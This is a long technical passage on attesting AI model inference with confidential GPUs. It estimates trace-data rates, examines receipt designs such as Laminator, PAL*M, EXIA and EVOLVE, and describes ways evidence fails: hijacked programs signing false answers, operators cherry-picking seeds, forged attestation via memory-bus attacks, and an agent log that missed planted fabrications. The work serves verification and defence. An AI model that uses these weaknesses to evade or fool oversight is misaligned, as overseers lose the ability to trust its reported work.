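On a GPU server, an operator could put the checking software and its settings in the measured image. Launch-time attestation would then show that the server started with blocking turned on, and the server could add a list of the unsupported instructions in each kernel it loads. The verifier would not need a record of every block, because a forbidden jump at a protected instruction would halt the kernel instead of letting it produce an answer.

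The system's logs would be weaker evidence because they sit in ordinary GPU memory. An attacker who corrupts them can hide an earlier warning, but cannot get a forbidden jump past the check. Like NVIDIA's WarpGuard, the system relies on the host software being uncompromised, so the measured image would also have to include the approved driver.

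## How much trace data would a large model produce, and could anyone check it?

Under NVIDIA's WarpGuard, the object detector wrote 1.2 million 16-byte records per kernel launch, or 19 megabytes, and the image-sharpening network wrote 3.2 million, or 51 megabytes. One scientific benchmark that Lindenmeier and colleagues ran wrote 2.52 billion records, about 40 gigabytes. These were small programs on a small board, and a language model on a datacentre GPU launches kernels far more often.

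### An estimate for one datacentre GPU

Suppose a server launches 500 kernels in each decoding step, the turn of the engine's loop that adds one token to every answer in the batch. Each launch writes 20,000 records, and the GPU completes 50 steps a second. Full tracing would then produce

500 × 20,000 × 50 × 16 bytes = 8 gigabytes per second.

A log that records only kernel launches needs about 64 bytes per entry: 32 for the kernel's hash, 24 for the launch dimensions and 8 for a counter. That comes to 500 × 50 × 64 bytes = 1.6 megabytes per second, which is 5,000 times less.

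Measured launch counts and speeds can replace two of these assumptions. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, and Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *TaxBreak*, measured both on NVIDIA H100s. Only the 20,000 records per launch remain assumed:

| Model | Launches per step | Steps per second | Launch log | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B (Chen) | 283 | 67 | 1.2 MB/s | 6 GB/s |
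| Llama-3.2-1B (Vellaisamy and colleagues) | 848 | 53 | 2.9 MB/s | 14 GB/s |
| OLMoE-1B/7B (Vellaisamy and colleagues) | 9,305 | 4.6 | 2.8 MB/s | 14 GB/s |

The last two rows are approximate because their launch counts come from batches of four requests and their speeds from single requests. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many expert subnetworks. It needs 11 times as many launches per step as the small Llama model, but its log grows at about the same rate. Both ran in PyTorch's eager mode, which executes operations one by one without compiling them. In this mode, a single CPU thread launches every kernel, which limits the launch rate.

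Servers that replay CUDA graphs can log even less. Chen measured 85 steps a second for the Qwen model with CUDA graphs, so logging one 64-byte entry per replay would produce about 5 kilobytes a second. According to *CoRun* (2026), servers commonly use these graphs for decoding but launch kernels separately to process prompts, because prompt lengths vary too much for graphs. Prompts would therefore account for most of the log.

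The figure of 20,000 records is plausible but uncertain. *BOOST* (2026) reports that language-model kernels can launch thousands of thread blocks, each with several warps. A launch with 1,000 thread blocks of four warps, and five basic blocks per warp, would write 20,000 records, and a kernel with a long loop would write more. At the 1,700 to 42,000 records seen in most of the WarpGuard networks, the Qwen model would produce between 0.5 and 13 gigabytes of trace data a second.

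### Could a verifier keep up?

In the 8-gigabyte example, each decoding step produces 160 megabytes of records. A 300-token answer would come with 48 gigabytes of records, although other requests in the batch would share them.

The verifier would have to check 500 million records a second from each GPU. A processor core running at 3 gigahertz has six clock cycles for each record, which is too few to find the warp's previous block and look up the jump. If a check took 100 cycles, the verifier would need about 17 cores for every GPU, which is expensive but possible. Sending 64 gigabits a second from each GPU to a distant verifier would probably be harder.

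The existing prototype falls well short of this. Its collector runs inside the traced program and shares a CPU core with it. Lindenmeier and colleagues suggest moving the collector to a separate process with several cores. Their verifier divides the work by kernel, so a program that spends most of its time in one kernel would overload one worker thread and leave the others idle. Dividing the work by launch would spread it more evenly.

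Confidential mode adds further overhead. On the Jetson board, the GPU can write records straight into memory that the CPU reads. According to Gu and colleagues, a kernel that uses the GPU's protected memory on an H100 in confidential mode cannot access memory outside it. The GPU would therefore have to store the records first. A copy engine would then encrypt them and move them to a shared buffer, and the confidential virtual machine would decrypt them.

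### Ways to shrink the record

An operator can reduce the traffic by giving up some of the evidence. Using the same example:

| What the verifier receives | Data rate | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Every block record | 8 GB/s | No recorded detail |
| One record per function, if each kernel is a single function | 1.6 GB/s | Branches inside the kernel |
| Block records for a random 1% of steps | 80 MB/s | Most attacks that last only a few steps |
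| Kernel launches only | 1.6 MB/s | Everything inside the kernel |
| One hash per launch | 0.8 MB/s | The location of any error |
| A verdict from a checker inside the TEE | Negligible | The chance to re-examine the records |

Sampling works well against attacks that last many steps. If an attack affects all 300 steps of an answer, a 1% sample has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the attack lasts a single step, the chance is only 1%. Sampling also requires that the attacker can't tell which steps the server is tracing, which is hard to guarantee because a hijacked kernel could time itself and behave normally when tracing slowed it down. A complete launch log would complement sampling by catching a substituted kernel at any step, and would add only 1.6 megabytes a second.

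A checker inside the TEE could examine each record, discard it and send out a signed verdict, as in MITRE's draft standard. But the full 8 gigabytes a second would still have to move from the GPU to the CPU, and nobody could later search the discarded records for attacks the checker missed.

The records could also be more compact. Each one repeats the function and warp numbers, but a conditional branch has only two outcomes, so one bit is enough if all the threads in a warp take the same path. Replacing every 16-byte record with one bit would cut the data rate in the example to 63 megabytes a second. The saving would be smaller in practice, because an attacker can send returns and indirect jumps anywhere, so their records need a full address.

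*Warpline* (Yin, Grover and Zhou, 2026) describes a tool for tuning GPU kernels that uses a related method. Where a warp always passes several recording points in sequence, the tool identifies the group once and then stores only the times. This is safe for performance work, but if an attacker jumped into the middle of a group, the assumed sequence would no longer hold and a verifier could misread the record.

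### Why a single path hash fails

A hash would shrink the record most, but Lindenmeier and colleagues decided against it because computing it used GPU processor time and made the system less responsive. The verifier would also have nothing to check until the kernel finished, and a mismatch would not show where the path went wrong.

The verifier also has to know the correct hash in advance. C-FLAT could calculate it for a small single-threaded program, but thousands of warps on a GPU run in an order that changes from run to run. A single chain covering all of them would change too, even if each warp followed the same path. Giving each warp its own chain solves this, but with 4,000 warps per launch and 32 bytes per hash, the example would still produce 3.2 gigabytes a second. The GPU could instead report each distinct hash with the number of warps that produced it, which would save a lot of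 space if most warps followed one of a few paths.

The valid paths also depend on the length of the input. Suppose an attention kernel reads earlier tokens in groups of 128, and a conversation can contain up to 16,384 tokens. The kernel's loop can validly run from 1 to 128 times for each request. A batch of 32 requests therefore has 128³² = 2²²⁴ possible combinations of loop counts, far too many to list. A verifier could calculate the correct counts from the input lengths, if it could trust those lengths.

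Batching can change which kernels run. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's library consistently chose one kernel for each type of dense matrix multiplication during decoding, but up to seven for the same operation in Llama-3-8B when prompt sizes varied. CUDA graphs make decoding more predictable because a server can pad a batch of 31 tokens to 32 and reuse the kernel sequence it recorded for that size.

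Mixture-of-experts models are the hardest case. According to *GEM* (2026), Qwen3-235B uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token. That allows about 1.4 trillion combinations of experts per token at each layer. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that the number of tokens sent to each expert determines the size of the arrays, so the CPU may have to wait for the GPU before it can determine what to launch.

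An approved list of kernels remains practical even here. In one OLMoE run with 93,053 launches, Vellaisamy and colleagues counted only 222 distinct kernel names. The verifier would need a rule for working out the expected launches from the router's choices. It would also have to trust those choices, because an attacker who altered the router's scores could produce a different but equally valid path.

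### Faster tracers

Tools for tuning GPU kernels now record events with much less overhead than NVBit, which has to save and restore the program's state around every inserted call. *Xtrace* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracer that avoids this by inserting a few instructions into the compiled kernel, using registers that the kernel does not need at that moment. Recording each stage of a kernel's work slowed it by 0.9–2.7%, and even recording every memory access slowed it by only 0.7–5.4%.

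The second result suggests that tracing every basic block on the GPU might also have acceptable overhead, although nobody has built an attestation system this way. If so, better engineering could reduce the slowdown in NVIDIA's prototype, but faster tracing would not reduce the amount of data.

Yin and colleagues report that their tracing tool slowed 35 kernels on an NVIDIA B200 by a median of 1.2%. It also traced closed-source kernels from NVIDIA's cuBLAS and cuDNN libraries, with slowdowns of 0.2–3.1%. The tool takes 13 to 77 seconds to prepare each kernel, so it would suit a server with a fixed set of kernels better than one that compiles new ones as it runs. It records only selected events, such as waiting for data, rather than every block.

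These two tools leave the original code almost intact, so a verifier could more easily confirm that a traced kernel was the approved one plus some recording instructions. Tracers that add their instructions before compilation can cause the compiler to rearrange the whole kernel. Huang and colleagues found that two tracers of this kind preserved only 8–48% of the original instructions in the worst cases, compared with 94–98% for their own.

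*gpu_ext* (2025) runs small monitoring programs on the GPU using eBPF, which Linux uses to add checked code to its kernel. Its tools slowed a small Llama model by 3–14%, compared with 85–87% for NVBit. *gpu_ext* keeps frequently used data on the GPU because reaching data on the CPU was about 6,000 times slower. *SigmaTrace* (2026) records network transfers that GPUs start without the CPU, with as little as 1.3% overhead in a test on 128 GPUs. These records could reveal a hijacked GPU kernel sending data to an unexpected machine.

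None of this makes the records secure. The Xtrace tool passes the address of its trace buffer to the kernel as an extra parameter, so an attacker who hijacked the kernel could find and erase the records more easily than under NVIDIA's WarpGuard.

### What outsiders cannot inspect

A tracer for NVIDIA GPUs has to work with machine code that the company does not fully document. Huang and colleagues had to decode 1,588 instructions for the H100's generation alone. Each instruction contains control bits, which tell the GPU how long to wait before the next instruction and which earlier results the current one needs. If a tracer sets these bits wrongly, the kernel may read a register before the correct value arrives, which could corrupt the model's answer.

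Intel Processor Trace and Arm CoreSight are built into CPUs and record a program's branches. Attestation systems based on them have had overheads below 5%. Lindenmeier and colleagues know of no publicly available equivalent for NVIDIA GPUs.

The connection between the CPU's record and the GPU's work is also difficult to check. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined six routes by which data travels between a confidential virtual machine and an H100. They could not determine whether the CUDA route protects the data's secrecy or integrity, because the CUDA runtime and the part of the driver that programs use directly are closed-source. This route carries the kernels, their arguments, their launch settings and the command queues, which are what a launch log describes.

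The researchers replaced an encryption library with a modified copy and watched the driver request keys for encrypting data and verifying commands, but they could only infer how the driver used those keys. They did not find a flaw in this route, but a customer has to trust NVIDIA that the GPU receives the launches that the CPU logged.

On another route, which the driver uses to manage the GPU, they found that the commands were encrypted but their positions in the queue were not. An attacker controlling the host might be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands without reading them. This is a good reason to open the CUDA route to inspection, although it does not show that kernel launches have the same weakness.

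### Hardware that could help

Lindenmeier and colleagues propose adding a hash engine to future GPUs. It would summarise a kernel's execution path without using the processors that run the model. This would remove most of the tracing overhead and traffic, but the verifier would still need to know which hashes were valid.

The other proposal is a circuit that would send the addresses of executed code directly to protected CPU memory. It would record the full execution path, and a hijacked kernel could not erase addresses already sent. However, the CPU would still have to receive and check an enormous number of records. Neither proposal includes a detailed design or cost estimate.

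Outside researchers cannot add such circuits to NVIDIA's chips. Graviton, a 2018 proposal for secure GPUs, ran only in emulation because it required changes to the GPU's command processor.

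## What does attesting only inputs and outputs certify?

In the earlier estimate, a full trace of one 300-token answer came to 48 gigabytes. Input-output attestation leaves out the trace and signs only the two ends of the computation. The signed statement is that a measured program P, holding a model with hash H(M) and given the input x, returned y in answer to the challenge c. In symbols, the evidence is

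Sign(P, H(M), H(x), H(y), c),

where only the TEE can use the signing key. The challenge is usually the verifier's nonce, and the whole statement takes up a few kilobytes.

The verifier checks the signature, compares P and H(M) with approved values, and hashes its own copies of x and y. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, describes an SGX or TDX attestation as a certificate "showing that something came from software with a certain hash". To conclude that y = M(x), someone must also read the code behind P and confirm that it signs a statement only after running the model on the input. The verifier needs no list of permitted paths, but must trust that the program behaved as written.

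### A receipt for one chat turn

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for normal human body temperature and gets an answer in Fahrenheit. The customer then asks, "And in Celsius?", and the chatbot replies, "About 37 degrees." A receipt for this second turn must also cover the first, because if the server had replaced the first question with one about the boiling point of water, the correct answer to "And in Celsius?" would be 100 degrees.

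| Field | Contents | What the operator could change if it were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Launch measurements of the virtual machine | The serving code and its safety filters |
| GPU evidence | NVIDIA's attestation for the attached GPU | The GPU, its firmware or its confidential mode |
| Model | Hashes of the weights and the tokenizer | The model |
| System prompt | Hash of the operator's instructions | The instructions |
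| History | Hash of the first question and answer | What "And in Celsius?" refers to |
| Message | Hash of "And in Celsius?" | The question |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limit, random seed | How the server picks each token |
| Output | Hash of "About 37 degrees." | The answer |
| Challenge | The customer's nonce | Whether the answer is new |

Published designs include most of these fields. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a signature over the system prompt, the inputs, the model's measurement, the output and a nonce. *EigenAI* (2026) adds the software container, GPU type, driver version, sampling policy and seed, so that another machine can use its receipts to recompute the answer.

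A TDX report has room for only 64 bytes of custom data, so the program would hash all the fields together and put the hash there. The program also doesn't need to request a hardware report for every turn. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the TEE creates a signing key for each session, the attestation report certifies that key, and the program uses it to sign the evidence.

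The customer can recompute the hashes of the messages and the answer, but not the hash of a confidential system prompt. They can still compare the prompt's hash with one an auditor has approved or with the one in an earlier receipt. Hashing alone does not keep a short message private, since anyone who sees the receipt can hash likely messages and check for a match. Mixing a secret random value into each hash prevents this.

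The program should hash the text that the model receives, which may differ from what the customer sent. For example, a server may drop the oldest turns of a long conversation. It may also switch to a backup model when the first is busy. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) recommends recording such events, along with any tools used and any safety intervention. *AEX* (2026) covers services that pass requests through intermediaries. Each intermediary signs a receipt for any change it makes to the request or the output, so the customer can trace the delivered answer back to the original one.

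### Laminator

*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) implements input-output attestation for small classifiers running in SGX enclaves. A Python script called a measurer reads the model and the input into the enclave and hashes them as it reads. This prevents the host, which controls the disk, from swapping a file between the hash and its use. The script then runs the model with PyTorch, hashes the result and obtains a signed report from the processor.

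Gramine, the software that runs Python inside the enclave, includes the hashes of the scripts and libraries in the launch measurement. The SCONE programs that Gregor and colleagues attacked lacked this protection. The verifier also keeps a list of the claims each enclave may sign, so an enclave approved for measuring accuracy cannot sign a claim about an individual answer.

Laminator can attest to a dataset's statistics, a training run, a test score or a single answer. Because each statement contains hashes, a verifier can link the statements together. One might show that model M was trained on a certain dataset, another that M scored 81% on a certified test, and a third that M gave a particular answer.

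Attestation lengthened a training run by at most 0.32% and an accuracy test by at most 0.35%. It added between 39% and 3,955% to the time needed for a single answer, because the hardware took 23 to 32 milliseconds to produce a report, while the smallest model loaded and ran in less than a millisecond.

Signing with a key created at start-up took at most 4.8 milliseconds. The total overhead with this method was 17–117%. The results table and Asokan's slides give it as 0.17–1.17%, but those numbers are fractions mislabelled as percentages. For the smallest model, the method added 0.88 milliseconds to a baseline of 0.75, which is an overhead of 117%. For the image classifiers, nearly all of the overhead was time spent hashing the weights again for each answer.

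### PAL\*M

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends Laminator's approach to language models. It runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 and includes the GPU's attestation in its evidence. It can attest to preprocessing a dataset, measuring the distribution of an attribute in it, training, fine-tuning, quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits), evaluation, a single answer, or a turn in a chat session. Whoever requests the operation receives the evidence and can pass it to a regulator, who doesn't need to contact the server.

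Large datasets create a problem that did not arise in Laminator. They may not fit in the virtual machine's protected memory. In that case they stay on a disk that the host controls, and the training program reads records from them in random order. If the program hashed the whole file first, the host could change a record afterwards. A hash chain over the records would not work either, because the reading order differs from run to run.

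PAL\*M uses an incremental multiset hash, which gives the same value for the same items in any order:

MSH(S) = ∏ h(b)^n(b) mod q.

Here the product runs over the distinct items b in the collection S, n(b) is the number of times b occurs, h turns an item into a number, and q is a large prime. Each item is a record joined to its index in the dataset.

For example, suppose a program reads three records, A, B and C, and the hash uses a tiny prime, q = 101. If h(A|1) = 5, h(B|2) = 7 and h(C|3) = 12, reading the records in order gives 5 × 7 × 12 = 420, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 101. Reading them in the order 3, 1, 2 also gives 16. If the host returns C when the program requests record 1, and A when it requests record 3, the program hashes C|1 and A|3 instead. If these hashes are 20 and 9, the result is 20 × 7 × 9 = 1,260, which leaves 48, and the verifier detects the swap.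 Without the indices, the swap would not change the hash, because the program would still have read A, B and C once each.

PAL\*M itself uses SHA-256 and a 2,048-bit prime. The program must read every record exactly once, so an operation that samples only part of a dataset would need a different structure, such as a hash tree. If a dataset's publisher has released only an ordinary hash, PAL\*M can produce a separate attestation that that hash and the multiset hash came from the same data.

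### What PAL\*M costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues give the overhead as less than 11% for common operations. Their tables go slightly higher, to 11.4%, and they calculate the overhead as a share of the total time, including attestation. The last column here instead shows the increase over the same job without PAL\*M:

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, dataset in memory | 401.6 min | 401.7 min | 0.01% |
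| Training GPT-2, dataset on disk | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, dataset on disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Quantising Llama-3.1-8B | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5.1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, dataset on disk | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat session, 50 prompts | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 12.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, single prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
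| Preprocessing 1% of BookCorpus, on disk | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 60% |
| Measuring an attribute of BookCorpus, on disk | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |

For datasets on disk, the multiset hash takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, regardless of the operation. This adds little to the 300 milliseconds a language model spends on each record, but a lot to the four milliseconds a simple statistic takes. An operator can compute the dataset statistics once and reuse the result. A version of the hash based on elliptic curves cut the measuring time by 47%.

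In the two chat tests, most of the extra time was spent hashing Llama's 15 gigabytes of weights, which took about 27 seconds. Hashing took only about one second longer for the 50-prompt session than for the single prompt. A server that hashed its weights once at start-up, as *Trusted Model Environment* proposes, would therefore add very little time to each turn.

### What the formal proof covers

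Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked PAL\*M's protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. The attacker in their model controls the network, the disk and the host. They checked four versions, with datasets in memory or on disk and with outputs public or private.

Tamarin confirmed that such an attacker could not learn the signing keys, forge a report, substitute a different virtual machine image, or attach the wrong input or output to a valid report. In the private versions, the output also stayed secret.

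The model represents the machine-learning operation as a single abstract function that always works correctly, so it does not cover bugs in PyTorch, the measurer or the GPU kernels. It also treats the virtual machine and GPU as one trusted unit and excludes physical attacks and side channels.

### Measuring every input

A receipt covers one request, but an attacker could have hijacked the server through an earlier one. *EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by recording everything that enters an enclave after launch. It treats the program as a state machine, with each input moving it from one state to the next. If the program started in an approved state and received only the inputs the user intended, it should still be in a trusted state, so nobody needs to trace the path it took.

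In EXIA, a component with higher privileges than the program receives each input first. It copies the input to memory that the host cannot change, hashes it, and only then passes it on. For each input eᵢ it extends a chain,

EIMᵢ = H(EIMᵢ₋₁, H(eᵢ)),

where EIM stands for external-input measurement. A malicious input enters the chain before it can do any harm, and the hijacked program lacks the privileges to erase it. The user keeps a copy of the inputs, computes the same chain and compares the results. Interrupts that return the program to the state it was in do not enter the chain, so ordinary variations in timing do not cause false alarms.

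If one of the user's own files crashes the program, the chain still matches. Huang and colleagues consider this a reliability problem, not a security problem.

On an AMD server, EXIA added 0.44–5.89% to the training time of two small image classifiers and 0.53–18.30% to their inference time, with the highest figures at the smallest batch sizes. It added 0.47% when training a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. The GPT-2 test ran in an emulator using Penglai, a research TEE for RISC-V processors, so its figure is only a rough guide to real hardware.

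None of these tests used a GPU. If a GPU were outside the protected area, its results would be external inputs, and the verifier could not predict them without redoing the arithmetic. Hashing was slow on the AMD server, at 1.51 milliseconds for every four kilobytes. This is acceptable for a prompt, but hashing 15 gigabytes of weights would take about an hour and a half. An operator could use faster hashing or put the weights in the measured image.

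### Why EXIA does not suit a shared server

EXIA works only if the verifier knows every input. This is realistic for training on a public dataset, since anyone can download the data and compute the chain. It also works for a program with a single user, or with several users willing to show each other their inputs.

A commercial chatbot meets none of these conditions. Suppose a server processes requests from 32 customers in one batch. Alice knows her own prompt but not the other 31, so she cannot compute the chain. Giving her the other prompts would violate those customers' privacy. A separate enclave for each customer would solve the problem, but the operator would lose the efficiency of batching.

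The server could instead keep a separate chain for each customer. Alice's chain would then match even if Bob had sent a prompt that hijacked the shared program and changed her answer.

An auditor with access to all 32 prompts could check the full chain, but this would show only that the host had delivered the prompts unchanged. EXIA assumes that the attacker is the host and that users' inputs are harmless. On a public service, any customer may be the attacker, and Bob's malicious prompt would pass the check because it is the input he meant to send.

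### The cost of a confidential GPU

PAL\*M's overheads exclude the overhead of the TEE itself, because the comparison runs also used TDX. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the TEE's overhead by running the same jobs on a server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential computing on and off. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company.

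Confidential computing reduced serving throughput by about 1–3% with well-tuned software and often by 30–40% with standard software. Training on all eight GPUs took 10–13% longer with 16-bit arithmetic and 24% longer in a test with 8-bit arithmetic.

The GPU did its arithmetic at almost full speed. Most of the single-GPU loss came from communication with the CPU. Launching a kernel took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5, because the CPU must send the command over an encrypted channel. A vLLM server that made about 185 launches per decoding step therefore lost 2.3 milliseconds on each step. CUDA graphs reduce this delay.

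Confidential mode also makes the CPU wait while it copies each new token back from the GPU. On an unmodified SGLang server, this cut throughput for a small Qwen model from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. Moving the copy to a separate CPU thread and applying other patches reduced the throughput loss to under 1% in most tests of a larger model.

When a model spans several GPUs, the GPUs also have to encrypt the data they exchange, and software cannot remove this overhead. For a mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs, the performance loss was 14.4% when answers were 256 tokens long but about 3% at 2,048 tokens. With four GPUs, the loss at 2,048 tokens halved to 1.5%.

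Other measurements suggest that many operators would lose more than 3%. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found losses of 13–27% on a B300 and also traced them to communication between the CPU and GPU. Changing one scheduling setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports throughput losses of 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another on the older H100, the type of GPU that PAL\*M used.

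Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long it takes to perform attestation or start the confidential virtual machine. They found that NVIDIA's kernel-profiling tools are disabled in confidential mode to prevent leaks from protected memory, so an operator cannot use them to add a trace to the receipt.

### What a valid receipt leaves open

Even if the TEE works perfectly, the answer may be wrong. If the chatbot had given body temperature as 47 degrees Celsius, its receipt would have been just as valid. If the receipt is linked to an attested test score, the customer can see how often the model was right on that test, but not whether it is right this time. Including a safety filter in the measured program shows that the server had the filter, but the filter may still have missed a dangerous answer.

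The measured code may also contain a mistake. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. Attestation can show that a developer ran a particular implementation of it, but a bug in that implementation could still leak personal data.

A hijacked program is a more direct threat, because it can use the signing key. An attacker who takes over the server through a malformed request could make it sign a false answer alongside the correct model hash. A bit flip or weight update after start-up also would not change the model hash in the receipts. Rehashing the weights for every answer would narrow this gap, but at PAL\*M's speed it would add 27 seconds to each turn. Asokan's slides list run-time attacks among the limitations of both Laminator and PAL\*M.

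Much of the PAL\*M team has since built EVOLVE, which is designed to detect some of these attacks. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler tool that sends most of a program's memory writes and all its calls to addresses chosen at run time through a monitor in the virtual machine's firmware. The monitor sets a flag to 1 when a request starts and changes it to 0 if code outside the requested model tries to write the output. The signed report includes the flag, so a customer can also tell if another model on the same machine produced the answer.

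EVOLVE made requests take 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for simple neural networks. The test programs ran directly on the firmware, without an ordinary operating system. The monitor checks CPU code, so it would miss a hijacked GPU kernel. A bug in the requested model's own code could also corrupt the answer without changing the flag.

Finally, receipts provide no evidence about requests that have none. *Notarized Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that holds twenty receipts but returns only ten. All ten pass every check, and none reveals that the others exist. Chaining the receipts helps only if the server records every request. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a hash chain over an AI agent's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software caught all 28.

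An operator could exploit this by running the same prompt twenty times with different random seeds and releasing only the answer it liked best. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest giving each nonce an expiry time, which limits how many attempts the operator can make. They also suggest accepting only chat-session receipts, which include the earlier turns.

Customers could send copies of their receipts to several independent logs, so that no one running a single log could hide a receipt. This would help a regulator count the requests customers made, but not those the operator ran for itself on a server that issued no receipts.

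## Can evidence from the provider's own machine be trusted?

Receipts and traces come from a machine that the provider runs and often owns. Before relying on them, a verifier has to consider whether the suspect program could have altered the record, whether anyone could have forged the signature, and who decided that the evidence was acceptable.

### Where the recorder sits

A recorder is easiest to place inside the program it monitors. A Python audit hook or an instruction added to a GPU kernel can capture details that are hard to reconstruct from outside, such as which function ran or how many tokens a request contained. But a hijacked program can often access its own recorder, as with the trace buffer in NVIDIA's WarpGuard. Extending a hardware register with each entry limits the damage, because software cannot undo an extension. The attacker then can't erase entries made before the hijack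 but can add false ones afterward, and the verifier may not know where those begin.

The recorder can instead run in the same confidential virtual machine with more privileges than the program. AMD's SEV-SNP divides such a machine into four privilege levels. Spina and colleagues describe a checker at the highest level that watches an operating system running two or three levels below it. An attacker who takes over that operating system cannot write to the checker's memory. EXIA and EVOLVE rely on a similar separation.

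A checker at this level reads raw memory, so its developers must work out what each structure means and may overlook some. For example, a checker that hashes the system-call table and lists the loaded modules would miss an attacker who redirects functions through Linux's own tracing features, because this changes neither the table nor the list. Spina and colleagues require any implementation with this gap to disclose it alongside its verdicts.

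Separate hardware is even harder to tamper with. Gu and colleagues found evidence that a dedicated security processor on the H100 produces the GPU's attestation report, and that no other part of the chip can read the fused key used to sign it. A hijacked kernel therefore can't sign a false report. However, the processor reports only on firmware and configuration, not on kernels, and its own firmware is closed. It also can't protect the GPU from the confidential virtual machine, which has full rights to configure the GPU. An attacker who controls the virtual machine can send the GPU malicious kernels, and the GPU's report will still pass.

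For a model server today, a privileged checker inside the virtual machine is probably the best compromise. It would still depend on instrumented kernels for evidence of what happens on the GPU, at least until someone builds a hardware tracer like the one Lindenmeier and colleagues proposed.

### Physical attacks

All these recorders depend on the TEE's hardware. Server processors encrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory, but their makers left out some safeguards in order to protect so much memory at an acceptable speed. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same bytes, and the processor cannot check whether the data it reads is the latest version. Since 2025, researchers have exploited these weaknesses with cheap circuit boards that sit between a server and its memory modules.

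*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, disclosed in October 2025, that needed less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign a TDX report containing any measurement on any computer, even one without a TEE.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result without stealing a key. The attacker needs only one brief visit to install a board made from $159 of parts. The team started their own virtual machine on an Intel server and replaced its launch measurement with that of an approved one. The server then signed the false measurement. In TDX's default mode, they could also copy the memory of another customer's virtual machine. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP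 Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop was the first such attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading its data. DDRop can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD servers, but the team describes forged attestation only for Intel.

The GPU's own memory is a harder target because it sits inside the chip package. Gu and colleagues note that probing it would risk destroying the chip, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks. But an attacker can get past GPU attestation without tampering with the GPU. Chuang and colleagues combined a forged TDX report with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. They ran a language-model application with no TEE protection, and the customer's checks still passed.

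MITRE's draft standard would tie the two reports together by deriving the GPU's nonce from the same values as the CPU's. This would prevent someone from reusing an old GPU report, but an attacker who can forge the CPU's report could still calculate the right nonce and request a fresh report from any genuine GPU they can access.

Some recent attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious hypervisor can read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory on AMD SEV-SNP, or forge valid attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes software that extracts the root secret behind the signing keys of first-generation SEV-SNP processors. Both attacks matter to customers who chose a TEE because they did not trust the hypervisor.

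### How the vendors replied

Intel and AMD do not claim to stop attacks on the memory bus. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that NVIDIA learned of the TEE.Fail attack in June 2025 and acknowledged it.

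A software update cannot fix the underlying problem on Intel's current processors. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption through microcode, the low-level code a manufacturer can update after sale. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for new hardware unrealistic.

The remaining protection is physical security, such as locks and guards. Asad and colleagues trust a cloud company not to attack its machines physically, but don't trust it as operator of the hypervisor. This distinction makes some sense because a rogue engineer might misuse the hypervisor from a desk, while attaching a board to a server requires entering a guarded building and risking being seen. De Meulemeester and colleagues list others who might gain physical access, including contractors, people who handle hardware in transit, and governments that compel the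 owner to cooperate.

Ordinary attestation does not show whose building the machine is in. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines but provides no signed statement that a particular TDX or SEV-SNP machine belongs to Google. Someone could therefore run the same firmware in a basement and produce attestation that looked identical.

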